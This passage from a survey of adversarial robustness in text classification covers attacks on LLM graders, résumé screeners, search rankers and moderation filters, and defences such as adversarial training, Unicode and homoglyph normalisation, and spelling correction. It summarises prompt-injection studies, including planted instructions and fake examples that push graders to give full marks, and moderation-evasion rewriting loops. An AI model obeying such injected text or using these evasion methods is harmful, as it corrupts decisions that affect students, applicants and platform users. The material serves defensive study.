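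In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote answers to 60 questions in standard academic English, then altered only the style. They told two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, to grade the content and ignore the style. On a ten-point scale, informal essays lost 1.9 points with Llama and 1.2 with Qwen, and essays with non-native phrasing lost 1.35 and 0.9. Most changes of style had little effect on marks in mathematics and programming. The test used only 20 essay questions, but it suggests that a student with an informal style could gain more than a point by having a chatbot polish the wording.

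Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, found much smaller effects in a system that scores short answers about workplace and personal situations. GPT-5 models check each answer for particular qualities, such as a proposal for resolving a conflict, and a simple statistical model converts the results into a score from 1 to 5. The original answers scored 3.11 on average. The average fell to 2.98 with random errors in 30% of the characters, and to 3.00 when the answers were rewritten to lower their reading level from grade 10.5 to grade 4.7. Repeating the whole answer lowered the average to 2.82, whereas an earlier study of an automated scorer found that this raised scores.

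Looking for specific qualities probably makes the score less dependent on style, since a grader can still recognize a misspelled proposal. But Walsh and Ivan also used newer models and a different kind of test from Jadhav and colleagues, so the design may not explain the whole difference in results. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that administers the test. Their edits were random or general, and an attacker who searched for effective wording might have more success. Adding one stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the average score to 3.28, but that sentence makes a relevant claim and so changes the answer's meaning.

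Prompt injection has a larger effect on graders, but it adds content too. In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) assumed that students submit once and do not know the question or the grading instructions in advance. They tested three kinds of added text on 3,000 student answers. Scores rose in 56.9% of cases, averaged over five graders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 largely resisted direct instructions but was more vulnerable to a long series of invented examples in which weak answers received full marks. A teacher who read the submission would notice either kind of added text immediately.

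### Hiring and search ranking

Job applicants have a strong interest in passing automated screening, and some try to manipulate it. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that software can read but people can't see. About 1% of the résumés contained such text. More than 90% of the hidden passages only added material such as lists of skills, without giving the software any instructions. The share of résumés with hidden text rose sharply in 2024 and then fell slightly, but the number of such résumés kept growing because applicants submitted more résumés overall.

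These figures count attempts and do not show how many applicants got an interview as a result. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured success rates in a laboratory test. It paired LinkedIn profiles with job advertisements and had LLMs rate each pair as no match, a potential match or a strong match. Some kinds of added text raised the rating in more than 80% of cases.

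All of this added text changes the résumé's meaning. One of the attacks by Mu and colleagues invents work experience. If the software reports a strong match based on that experience, it has judged the text correctly, but the text is false. Employers need references and interviews to catch this, because a more robust classifier would not. Neither study measures the effect of rewording a truthful résumé. The results on peer review suggest that confident wording could help a very modest applicant, but that is an inference from a different task.

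*ResumeShield* (2026) tested nine ways of concealing instructions in synthetic résumés against a defence that looks for concealed text. The only instructions that got past the defence were ones the attacker had left visible, so a recruiter who opened the file could read them. Software and recruiters therefore complement each other well, but neither would find anything in a truthful but reworded résumé.

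Search ranking gives attackers a similar incentive and far more opportunity. A shop or website owner writes the page, profits from a higher position, can check it at any time and can edit the page repeatedly. Normally, nobody approves the order before customers see it. The attacker may also need only a small effect. If a language model scores two competing pages at 0.80 and 0.81, a reworded heading that adds 0.02 to the lower score reverses their order. A delay before the search engine reads the new version would slow the attacker. These judgements are based on how ranking works rather than on measured success rates, which could be much lower or higher.

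### Attacks outside the laboratory

Spam filters have the longest record of real attacks, since spammers were already disguising words and adding innocent ones in the early 2000s. More recently, the 5,002 Chinese posts that Jian and colleagues started with had all evaded moderation on real platforms. The résumés from hireEZ are evidence of attacks in hiring. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2025 case in which authors used prompt injection to manipulate the peer review of their papers.

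The cases in hiring and peer review involved added text, while those in moderation and spam also include altered wording. The difference may partly reflect what investigators can find, because hidden text leaves evidence in a file but a carefully reworded review or résumé looks like any other.

### How the uses compare

Moderation and mail filtering are the most exposed of these uses, because senders have a clear motive and can keep trying, and people seldom check what the filter lets through. An error does more harm in phishing detection than in moderation. Much the same reasons apply to search ranking, but without experimental support. Attackers get fewer attempts against grading and hiring systems, although a single wrong decision can seriously affect the people involved.

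How exposed a fact-checking application is depends on how its verdicts are used. A newsroom may review each verdict, while a platform may attach it to a post automatically. Internal analytics is the least exposed. If the festival only counts how many reviews mention the sound quality, few visitors have a reason to distort the count, and one wrong label hardly changes it. The exposure would increase if the festival started paying cinemas according to those counts.

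In the table, "E" marks ratings based on experiments or records of real use. The other ratings are based on reasoning. The last column covers how easily an attacker can fool the system, but not how much harm an error would cause.

| Use | Interested writer | Gain from one label | Visible outcome | Cheap retries | Person checks before harm | How easily fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | Yes (E) | Yes | Yes | Usually | Rarely, if the post passes | Very easily by layout (E) |
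| Spam and phishing filters | Yes (E) | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Seldom by one rewording, often with feedback (E) |
| AI-text detection | Yes | Yes | If the detector is public | If the detector is public | Sometimes | Easily by homoglyphs, for one detector (E) |
| Grading and peer review | Yes (E) | Yes | Late | No | Sometimes | Slightly to moderately by style, often by added text (E) |
| Hiring | Yes (E) | Yes | Seldom | Only with other employers | Usually, if shortlisted | Often by added text (E), perhaps by rewording |
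| Search ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps easily |
| Fact-checking | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Partly, because of fees and limits | Sometimes | On 20–40% of claims, for modern pipelines (E) |
| Internal analytics | Rarely | Rarely | No | No | Usually | Much like other classifiers of the same type |

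## Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a classifier on perturbed texts with their correct labels. The operator attacks the classifier, adds the texts that fooled it to the training data, retrains, and attacks again. The method comes from work on images, where attackers and defenders can measure small changes exactly. With text, the operator has to guess which changes an attacker will make, and the classifier may learn to resist only those.

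### The objective

Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the classifier's average loss on the training texts as small as possible. The loss $L$ measures how wrong an output is, usually as minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Adversarial training replaces each text's loss with the largest loss that any allowed perturbation of the text can cause:

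$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big)\Big].$$

In the formula, the attacker takes a text $x$ with correct label $y$ and picks the version $x'$ that gives the classifier the highest loss, from the set $S(x)$ of texts with the same meaning. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average of these highest losses over the training texts. The operator then chooses the parameters that minimize this average.

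In the synonym attack, the classifier assigned a 96% probability to the label "unfavourable" for the original 20-word film review. The loss on that review is $-\ln 0.96 \approx 0.04$, so ordinary training on it changes the parameters very little. Three synonym swaps lowered the probability to 44% and raised the loss to 0.82, about twenty times as large, so training on the altered review changes the parameters far more.

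Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for text. If each of the 20 words has eight synonyms, there are $9^{20} - 1$ altered reviews, or about 12 quintillion, before counting paraphrases. Words are discrete, so the search can't follow the gradient in small steps as it can with images. The worst text also changes whenever training updates the parameters. Practical methods use a text with a high loss instead of the one with the highest, so they underestimate the loss they are meant to reduce. A model that resists the texts they find may still fail on others. Some training methods provide proofs of robustness, but only for narrow sets of changes.

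### Training on substituted words

One approximation runs a real attack on the training texts. TextFooler would be slow for this purpose because it ranks words by deleting each one in turn. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduces a faster attack, A2T, which ranks all the words with one gradient calculation and checks similarity with a smaller model. Attacking 1,000 long film reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 seconds with TextFooler.

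1. Train the classifier normally for one pass through the data.
2. Take the training texts in random order and replace important words with synonyms until the label changes. Reject any synonym that is a different part of speech or takes the text too far from the original.
3. Keep the successful texts and skip the failures, until the altered texts amount to 20% of the dataset.
4. Train for one pass on the originals and the altered texts, all with their correct labels.
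5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 against the updated classifier, for three passes in all.

Altering more than 20% did not make the classifier more robust. The table shows attack success rates against BERT after ordinary training and after A2T training. PWWS and PSO are two other word-substitution attacks, which take their replacements from different dictionaries.

| Attack in the test | Long film reviews | Short film reviews | Yelp reviews | SNLI sentence pairs |
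|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |

Training nearly always lowered the success rate of attacks it had not used, as Yoo and Qi stress, but outside the long film reviews most of the reductions are only a few percentage points. TextFooler, which takes synonyms from the same kind of word vectors as A2T, still succeeded on over 90% of short film reviews. A2T's limits on editing are stricter, so its success rates are low even before training.

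Testing on old adversarial examples would have made the A2T-trained BERT look much more robust. It correctly labelled 94% of the long film reviews with which TextFooler had fooled the ordinary BERT, but when TextFooler attacked the trained model with a new search, it succeeded on 66%.

With adversarial training, clean accuracy rose from 93.97% to 94.49% on long film reviews and fell only slightly on SNLI, from 90.29% to 90.16%. But when a masked language model supplied the replacements, accuracy on SNLI fell to 87.87%, and TextFooler's success rate on Yelp reviews rose from 55.9% to 67.7%. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers often can't recover the original label of texts altered this way. Training on such texts with the original label therefore gives the classifier mislabeled examples.

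### Shifting the word vectors

The other approximation leaves the words alone and changes the numbers that represent them. Let $X$ be the vectors of a text's tokens and $\delta$ a shift whose total length may not exceed a small radius $\varepsilon$. The objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X + \delta), y\big)\Big].$$

Vectors can change gradually, so training can follow the gradient as it does with images. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) does this in four steps.

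1. Look up the token vectors $X$ and add a small random shift.
2. Compute the loss, and from it two gradients, one for the shift and one for the classifier's parameters. Store the second.
3. Move the shift a short distance in the direction that raises the loss. If it is now longer than $\varepsilon$, shorten it.
4. After $K$ rounds of steps 2 and 3, update the parameters once, using the average of the $K$ stored gradients.

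An older, similar method updates the parameters using only the last and worst shift. FreeLB also uses the parameter gradients from the earlier rounds, which take little extra computation because calculating the shift already produces most of the values required. The classifier therefore learns from $K$ shifted versions of each text.

Zhu and colleagues call their adversary strictly stronger than one that edits text, because it can make changes that are impossible in text, but this is true only inside the radius. The vector for a good synonym may lie well outside it. A shift also cannot add a clause, reorder a sentence, or change the number of tokens, as a misspelling can. Most shifted points correspond to no text, so training effort goes to inputs that nobody can send.

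FreeLB was designed to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not as a security measure. It raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of a larger RoBERTa model from 88.5 to 88.8. These gains were useful in 2019, but they don't measure resistance to an attacker.

Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, used FreeLB to train Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, and then attacked it with character edits and synonyms. Accuracy under attack rose from the undefended model's 24% to 67% on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and from 41% to 65% on SIQA, which has questions about social situations. On CSQA, a set of common-sense questions, accuracy fell from 48% to 22%. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that robustness to shifted vectors carries over inconsistently to edited text.

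### A defence that may refuse

The same study proposes a hybrid of three modified versions of Llama 3 8B. One rejects an input if the probabilities for its first output token are spread too evenly. Another is trained to label its answers as sure or unsure. The third removes the strongest shared direction from the model's internal vectors, a direction that attackers may exploit. A small network uses 31 features of the input and of the three models' behaviour to pick which model will answer or refuse.

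The table shows accuracy under attack. HotpotQA contains questions that require several facts.

| Dataset | Undefended | FreeLB | Hybrid, answered texts only | Attacked texts refused by hybrid | Unaltered texts refused by hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 24.5% | 67.3% | 89.4% | 81.1% | 14.1% |
| HotpotQA | 51.0% | 43.8% | 79.9% | 90.0% | 22.2% |
| CSQA | 48.0% | 22.1% | 87.2% | 86.5% | 0.1% |
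| SIQA | 40.6% | 65.0% | 94.1% | 96.8% | 0.3% |

The largest gain, 65 percentage points on FEVER, is much less impressive once the refusals are counted. The hybrid answered about 19% of the attacked claims and got 89% of those right, so it correctly answered roughly 17% of all attacked claims, compared with 67% for FreeLB, which can't refuse. The hybrid's main strength is that it refuses most attacked texts while answering most unaltered ones. That could be valuable for a fact-checking application that sends refusals to a person, but less so for the festival, whose few editors would have to read every refused review.

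Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The undefended model scored higher on attacked HotpotQA questions (51%) than on unaltered ones (44%). On SIQA, the hybrid answered 3.2% of the attacked texts, yet the reported attack success rate is 3.9%. Abouzaid and colleagues leave attacks on the whole system for future work. An attacker who knew about the refusals would look for edits that keep the model confident.

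### Model size and computing power

The most thorough study of adversarial training for text classifiers is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025). It used classifiers built from two families of open models. The ten Pythia classifiers had from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and those built from the 2024 Qwen2.5 models had from 0.5 to 14 billion. The tasks included detecting spam, judging film reviews, and choosing the more helpful or more harmless of two chatbot conversations. Two artificial tasks involved checking whether two passwords match and deciding which of two words is longer.

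Each of their attacks leaves the text intact and appends a short string of tokens, usually nonsense. The strongest, GCG, uses gradients to choose ten tokens. BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens without gradients, and a simple baseline tries random tokens. The correct label stays the same because the full review or email is still there, but any reader would notice the addition.

Before adversarial training, larger classifiers were not reliably harder to fool. GCG succeeded on almost all film reviews against the smallest Pythia classifier and on fewer than 20% against the largest. But on spam, a Pythia classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task size made no difference. Among the Qwen2.5 classifiers, size helped somewhat on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

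Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round, they added 200 newly attacked texts to a pool and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the original data. They strengthened the attack each round because the classifiers soon resisted a fixed one. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved.

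Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked texts, to reach a given level of robustness. But finding the attacks and training on them takes more computation per round on a larger model, and the larger models used more in total. An operator with few examples and plenty of computing power would favour a large model, while one short of computing power would favour a small one.

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the computing power $D$ that the defender spends on adversarial training against the computing power $A$ that an attacker needs per text to reach a 2% success rate. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. A straight line on such a plot with slope $s$ means that

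$$A = cD^{s},$$

where $c$ is a constant, so doubling $D$ multiplies $A$ by $2^s$. With a slope of 1, an attacker would have to double as well just to keep the success rate at 2%. With a slope of 0.5, to take an example, the attacker would need only 41% more. If both sides double their spending at that slope, the attacker has more than enough and the success rate rises.

The slope was below 1 for every model size in the study, which favours the attacker. But larger models had higher lines, so the attacker needed more compute to overcome the same amount of defence compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that attacking could eventually take more compute than defending if this trend continues. That extrapolates beyond 12 billion parameters, and it compares a defender who trains once to protect every text with an attacker who needs compute for each text. However, a larger model also uses more compute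 to classify every ordinary message, which the plot leaves out.

### Attacks that were not in the training

Robustness to GCG carried over well to BEAST, a weaker attack that also appends tokens. It carried over less well when the attacker put the tokens elsewhere. When the string was inserted 90% of the way through the prompt, large models kept most of their robustness, but small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it was placed at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. A plausible explanation is that the classifiers had partly learned to ignore nonsense near the end of the prompt. Since robustness can fail when the same kind of string moves to the front, there is little reason to expect it to extend to paraphrases, which contain no nonsense.

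Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, compared more kinds of training on models that score texts. Such models are close to classifiers and matter for search ranking. One was a reranker, which orders search results, built on Qwen3-0.6B. An edit attack counted as successful if it moved an irrelevant passage to the top, and inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage counted if it raised the passage's score.

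| Training against | Simple character and word edits | Gradient-chosen swaps | Context-fitting swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 21.1% |
| Simple edits | 75.6% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 23.0% |
| Gradient-chosen swaps | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 21.8% |
| Shifted vectors | 91.1% | 97.6% | 94.9% | 20.1% |
| Insertions | 96.2% | 100% | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| Paraphrases | 95.9% | 98.3% | 94.5% | 21.1% |
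| All but paraphrases | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 0.3% |

Training against insertions almost eliminated successful insertions but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with edits. Training against edits did not help against insertions. Only training against both improved every measure, and it didn't reduce the quality of ordinary search results.

The success rates for edits look discouraging partly because the attacker could take up to 512 steps and try 256 candidates at each. Training made attacks take more steps even where it didn't prevent success. Simple edits took an average of 122 steps against the untrained reranker and 273 against the combined one, counting each failure as 512. That difference would matter more to an attacker limited to ten queries than to one with 100,000.

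Training on paraphrases gave little protection against typing errors, word swaps or insertions, so Tamber and colleagues left it out of the combination. None of their attacks was a paraphrase, so the results don't show whether paraphrase training protects against rewording.

### Training against rewrites

In August 2026, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*) trained a small classifier to find sentences that insert malicious instructions into the documents an AI agent reads. Inserting such instructions is prompt injection, and an instruction reworded to evade the classifier is also an adversarial example.

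They compared two kinds of adversarial training. One shifts the vectors that represent each sentence, and the other has an LLM paraphrase the malicious sentences. A setting $\alpha$ controls how much the altered texts count:

$$\text{total loss} = \alpha \times \text{loss on altered texts} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{loss on originals}.$$

The LLM wrote its paraphrases without any feedback from the detector, so producing them takes little compute. The test attacks were harder because they adapted to each defence. Both kinds of training helped, but training on the paraphrases generally worked somewhat better. Raising $\alpha$ made the agent safer but less useful. The balance varied between areas such as banking and travel, so an operator would have to choose $\alpha$ using its own data.

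Moderation models did much worse when the attacker adapted and their training data contained no purpose-made adversarial rewrites. Jian and colleagues, whose rewriting loop got Chinese posts past GPT-5.5 and other leading models, also tested three small open models before and after fine-tuning on real moderation data. The share of posts that got through fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for Qwen3-4B but rose from 91.2% to 91.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 90.6% to 92.5% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Most of Qwen3-4B's improvement was on pornographic posts, 98.6% of which got through before fine-tuning and 79.0% after. Gambling and fraud posts still got through 99.9% of the time.

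*Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) reports a far better result against a different attack. The attacker leaves the post's wording unchanged and gives the moderation model an argument for the wrong label, written as a human annotator might write it. Fine-tuning on similar arguments restored most of the lost accuracy.

| Model | Under attack, before | Under attack, after | Unaltered, before | Unaltered, after |
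|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3% | 84.6% | 76.0% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.2% | 86.2% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| Gemma3-4B | 32.9% | 85.9% | 73.5% | 87.6% |

The second experiment trained the models on the same type of attack that it used in the test, while the first trained them on ordinary moderation data and then let the attacker search again. Learning to ignore an added argument is also easier than learning to recognise a reworded insult, because the original post is still there to judge. The high figures are therefore weak evidence of how well fine-tuning would hold up against a new rewriting loop.

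Evaluators should also vary the model that writes the paraphrases. A classifier trained on one model's rewrites may learn that model's style instead of the meaning of the text. To guard against this, *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) trains a detector on texts from one paraphrasing tool, applied once or twice, and also tests it on rewrites by GPT-5.1, which produced none of the training data.

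### Clean accuracy and cost

Zhu and colleagues report that adversarial training has lowered the clean accuracy of image classifiers by as much as 10% on one standard dataset and 15% on another. Text classifiers often don't lose clean accuracy, as the A2T and Pythia results show. The exceptions tend to involve altered texts whose labels are no longer correct, or classifiers that depend heavily on a few cues, such as Furniturewala and Zubiaga's Jigsaw classifiers. Zeroing attention heads in those classifiers reduced clean accuracy less than training with finished adversarial examples did.

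Adversarial training is slow mainly because it has to search for altered texts. To train on 20,000 long film reviews, A2T must produce 4,000 adversarial examples before each of its three passes, or 12,000 in total. At the speeds that Yoo and Qi measured, this would take at least 20 hours, compared with 58 for TextFooler. Failed attempts would add more time. FreeLB avoids the word search but needs $K$ calculations for each batch of texts, where ordinary training needs one. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in a reasoning competition that used FreeLB on a small model and dropped it when moving to a larger one.

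In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the computation needed for a related method, which shifts values inside an LLM classifier instead of its input vectors. Searching for these shifts took about two-thirds of the computation when each attack used eight steps. They ran the search on a copy of the model that had a quarter of the units removed from some components, then applied the shifts to the full model. They also froze the model and trained a small correction with 0.0118% as many parameters. Together, these changes reduced the computation by 29.6% on average, with a moderate loss of robustness. Like Howe and colleagues, they mainly tested attacks that append tokens.

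### When the model belongs to a provider

The festival can't compute gradients for a hosted LLM, so it can't use FreeLB or any other method that shifts embedding vectors. It may still be able to train the model on altered texts, because providers let customers fine-tune even some of their most advanced models (Egler, 2025, *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*).

With 5,000 labelled reviews, the festival could follow A2T's proportions and add 1,000 altered ones. It would run a synonym search and a rewriting loop against its own prompt, then ask people to label the successful texts without seeing the original labels. This check matters more in training than in evaluation because an invalid training example can cause new errors, while an invalid test example distorts one figure. After fine-tuning, the festival should attack the new model with a fresh search, preferably with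 a different rewriting model.

If the festival fine-tunes a model through a service, it has to repeat the fine-tuning when the provider retires the underlying version. An operator who moderates abuse would also have to upload abusive text, which the provider may reject. Providers have reason to screen such data because, as Egler points out, malicious customers can use fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards.

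An operator can instead train a small classifier and run it in-house, which gives access to the gradients and allows any of these methods. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) provides free software that includes 16 attacks and can run adversarial training on BERT and similar models with a few lines of code. Many of the attacks are old, so an operator would want to add LLM rewrites. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) describes training on such rewrites as an existing defence for misinformation detectors.

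*A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) describes a text classifier trained on slightly shifted vectors and on messages with random character errors, which the developers added to about a quarter of the phishing emails and a twelfth of the legitimate ones. An early version caught 98.6% of the phishing in its usual test set but only 0.8% of a separate set of real phishing emails. The final version caught 97.8% and 87.3%, respectively. The developers credit the improvement to new data. They limited how many messages came from any one source, added matched pairs of contrasting messages and kept real phishing aside for testing. Adversarial training could not have made up for training data so unlike real phishing.

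The developers also built a test that other operators could copy. It takes phishing messages that the classifier catches, applies twelve kinds of change that leave the meaning intact, and reports a failure whenever a changed message gets through. Because it starts from messages the current version catches, it doesn't go out of date the way a fixed list of old attacks does, but it covers only the twelve kinds of change the developers thought of.

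## Cleaning the input before classification

Adversarial training works only on a model that the operator can train. Cleaning changes the text before the model receives it, so it also works with a hosted LLM. The film festival could add a cleaning step before it pastes a review into its prompt. If the cleaner restores an altered review to something close to the original, the classifier never processes the altered version.

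Input normalisation applies fixed rules to characters and spellings, while purification uses a model to rewrite or repair the text. Fixed rules are predictable and take little compute, but they undo only the alterations listed in advance. A model can undo more, though it has to infer what the writer meant.

### Why a Cyrillic letter survives Unicode normalisation

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, can represent some characters in more than one way. For example, "Å" can be a single character or an "A" followed by a ring that attaches to it. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, defines four normal forms, each of which converts such equivalents to one version.

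*Stringalign* (Moe and Roald, 2026) explains how the four Unicode normalization forms differ. NFC and NFD merge only representations that should look the same. NFC joins letters and marks into single characters where possible, while NFD splits them. NFKC and NFKD do the same but also merge characters that may look different, such as a Gothic "T" and a plain one.

Suppose a visitor writes that a film is "bland" but changes how the computer stores the "a". The table shows what NFKC does.

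| What the visitor uses | Code | After NFKC | What restores the plain "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width "ａ" | U+FF41 | U+0061, the plain "a" | NFKC |
| Bold mathematical "𝐚" | U+1D41A | U+0061, the plain "a" | NFKC |
| Accented "á" | U+00E1 | U+00E1 | Splitting off the accent and deleting it |
| Plain "a" plus a zero-width space | U+0061 U+200B | U+0061 U+200B | Deleting invisible characters |
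| Cyrillic "а" | U+0430 | U+0430 | A table of confusable characters |

Unicode normalization leaves a Cyrillic letter unchanged even when it looks like a Latin one, because the two belong to different alphabets and are not variants of the same letter. Merging them would garble Russian text.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) is the standard for such look-alikes, and its data include a table of them. The blogger paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, counts about 6,565 characters in the table and stresses that it is meant for detection. To check whether two usernames look alike, a program converts both to a "skeleton" and compares the results. The skeleton need not be readable, and the documentation of one such program on MetaCPAN, a library of Perl software, warns against displaying or storing it.

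Applying the table to a whole review would corrupt ordinary text. The table maps "m" to "rn", "1" to "l" and "0" to "O" because they look alike, so "film: 10/10" would become "filrn: lO/lO". A cleaner needs a selected table that only turns foreign look-alikes into Latin letters. The order of the steps also matters for the 31 characters on which the table and NFKC disagree. For example, the table maps the long "s" of old printed books to "f", which it resembles, while NFKC maps it to "s".

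### Normalise incoming text, but not the training data

Creanga and Dinu nearly eliminated their detector's homoglyph errors by restoring the Latin letters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger test that compares two places to apply such rules. Its detector of machine-written text is built on Microsoft's DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. The cleaner replaces homoglyphs using a selected table, standardises quotation marks and dashes, removes accents and invisible characters, and collapses repeated spaces.

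They trained the detector on cleaned or uncleaned data and tested each version on cleaned and uncleaned text. The test set was the hidden part of RAID, a public benchmark with 672,000 test texts, some altered in one of eleven ways. The table shows the share of machine-written texts the detector caught at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones.

| Training data | Incoming text | All test texts | Unaltered texts only |
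|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised | As received | 79.5% | 95.3% |
| Normalised | Normalised | 94.5% | 95.4% |
| As received | As received | 93.8% | 97.2% |
| As received | Normalised | 96.6% | 97.0% |

Normalising the incoming text helped in both cases, almost entirely by improving detection of texts with homoglyphs or zero-width spaces. A detector trained on data as received caught 85.8% of texts with homoglyphs and 73.8% of those with zero-width spaces. Normalising the incoming text raised both figures to 97.0%, the same as for unaltered text. Mady and colleagues highlight a much larger improvement, from 11.1% and 1.1%, but those starting figures come from a detector trained on normalised data, so the comparison mixes two kinds of training.

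Normalising the training data was harmful because it removed the adversarial examples. RAID contains many altered copies of the same texts. Once the cleaner had replaced the homoglyphs and removed the zero-width and extra spaces, those copies were identical to their originals, so deduplication deleted them. In a sample, this removed 35.4% of the texts. The detector then could not learn that a text with odd characters can still be machine-written.

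The evidence for leaving the training data uncleaned is weaker if the operator also normalises incoming text. The gain is then about two percentage points, from 94.5% to 96.6%, while three training runs of one set-up that differed only in their random starting values varied by 10.7 points. The detectors trained on normalised data also had fewer training texts. Still, leaving the data uncleaned takes no extra work and gives some protection against homoglyphs missing from the normalisation table.

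Normalisation did not help against rewording. The detectors caught between 76% and 90% of paraphrased texts, and normalisation explained little of that variation. It also did not worsen results on ordinary English. On other test sets, which contain no Unicode tricks, the results were the same to four decimal places with or without it.

### What a gap in the table costs

A table protects only against the characters it lists. In *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency*, Adjei and Ayivor (November 2025) measured how such gaps affect detectors of business email compromise, a fraud in which the sender poses as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. They put homoglyphs and invisible characters into 30% of the fraudulent emails. The results table gives the recall for these altered emails, which is the share of them that each detector caught.

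| Homoglyph table | CatBoost | Word-frequency model |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 93.12% | 98.91% |
| Small | 73.91% | 98.91% |
| None | 50.72% | 98.55% |

CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees, classified each email using 35 measurements, such as the average word length and the number of words about money. It probably depended so heavily on the table because a homoglyph stops a word from matching a word list. The other model, which weighs individual words and short phrases, hardly needed the table, most likely because each altered email still contained enough unaltered words to identify it.

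Those words may have been unusually revealing. The legitimate emails came from the energy company Enron in 2001 and 2002, and an LLM wrote all the fraudulent ones. A model could therefore tell them apart by period and style without recognising fraud. The figures for CatBoost are also uncertain. Its recall on altered emails was different in another of Adjei and Ayivor's tests, at 97.31%, perhaps because the two tests used different thresholds. The large drop without a table is convincing, but its exact size would differ in a real mail system.

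Operators also have to keep the table up to date, because a table copied into an application years ago will not include later additions. The Unicode Consortium issued its current security standard in August 2026, less than a year after its *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025).

### Correcting misspellings

Character rules cannot repair "doctro", because every letter in it is a normal Latin letter. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Danish Pruthi and colleagues, 2019) places a small neural network in front of the classifier to work out which word the writer meant. The network represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between them, so it represents "oevrlong" and "overlong" identically. It uses the neighbouring words to choose between candidates.

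It also needs a policy for words it does not recognise. It can leave the word alone, replace it with a neutral word such as "a", or pass it to a second network trained on a wider range of text.

Changing one well-chosen character per review reduced the accuracy of a BERT sentiment classifier from 90.3% to 45.8%. When a spelling corrector processed the reviews first, accuracy under attack was 75%. The corrector that recognised words best did not always protect the classifier best. Pruthi and colleagues explained this by the corrector's sensitivity, which they defined as the number of different outputs an attacker can get from it by misspelling a word in different ways.

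If every word in a 20-word review can come out of the corrector in two ways, the attacker can still produce

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

different texts for the classifier. If each word has only one possible output, the classifier always receives the same text, and misspellings achieve nothing even when that output is wrong. A corrector that turns every unknown word into "a" loses information, but it leaves the attacker fewer choices.

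### Giving similar words one code

Erik Jones and colleagues built a defence on this idea in *Robust Encodings* (2020). They grouped words that typing errors could confuse and gave each group one code. The classifier, again BERT, learned from the codes instead of the words. Because a misspelling can lead to only a few codes, the researchers could calculate the classifier's worst result over a whole family of typing errors. Across six language tasks, its accuracy in that worst case averaged 71.3%. An earlier typing-error corrector averaged 35.3% against an attack that used a simple search.

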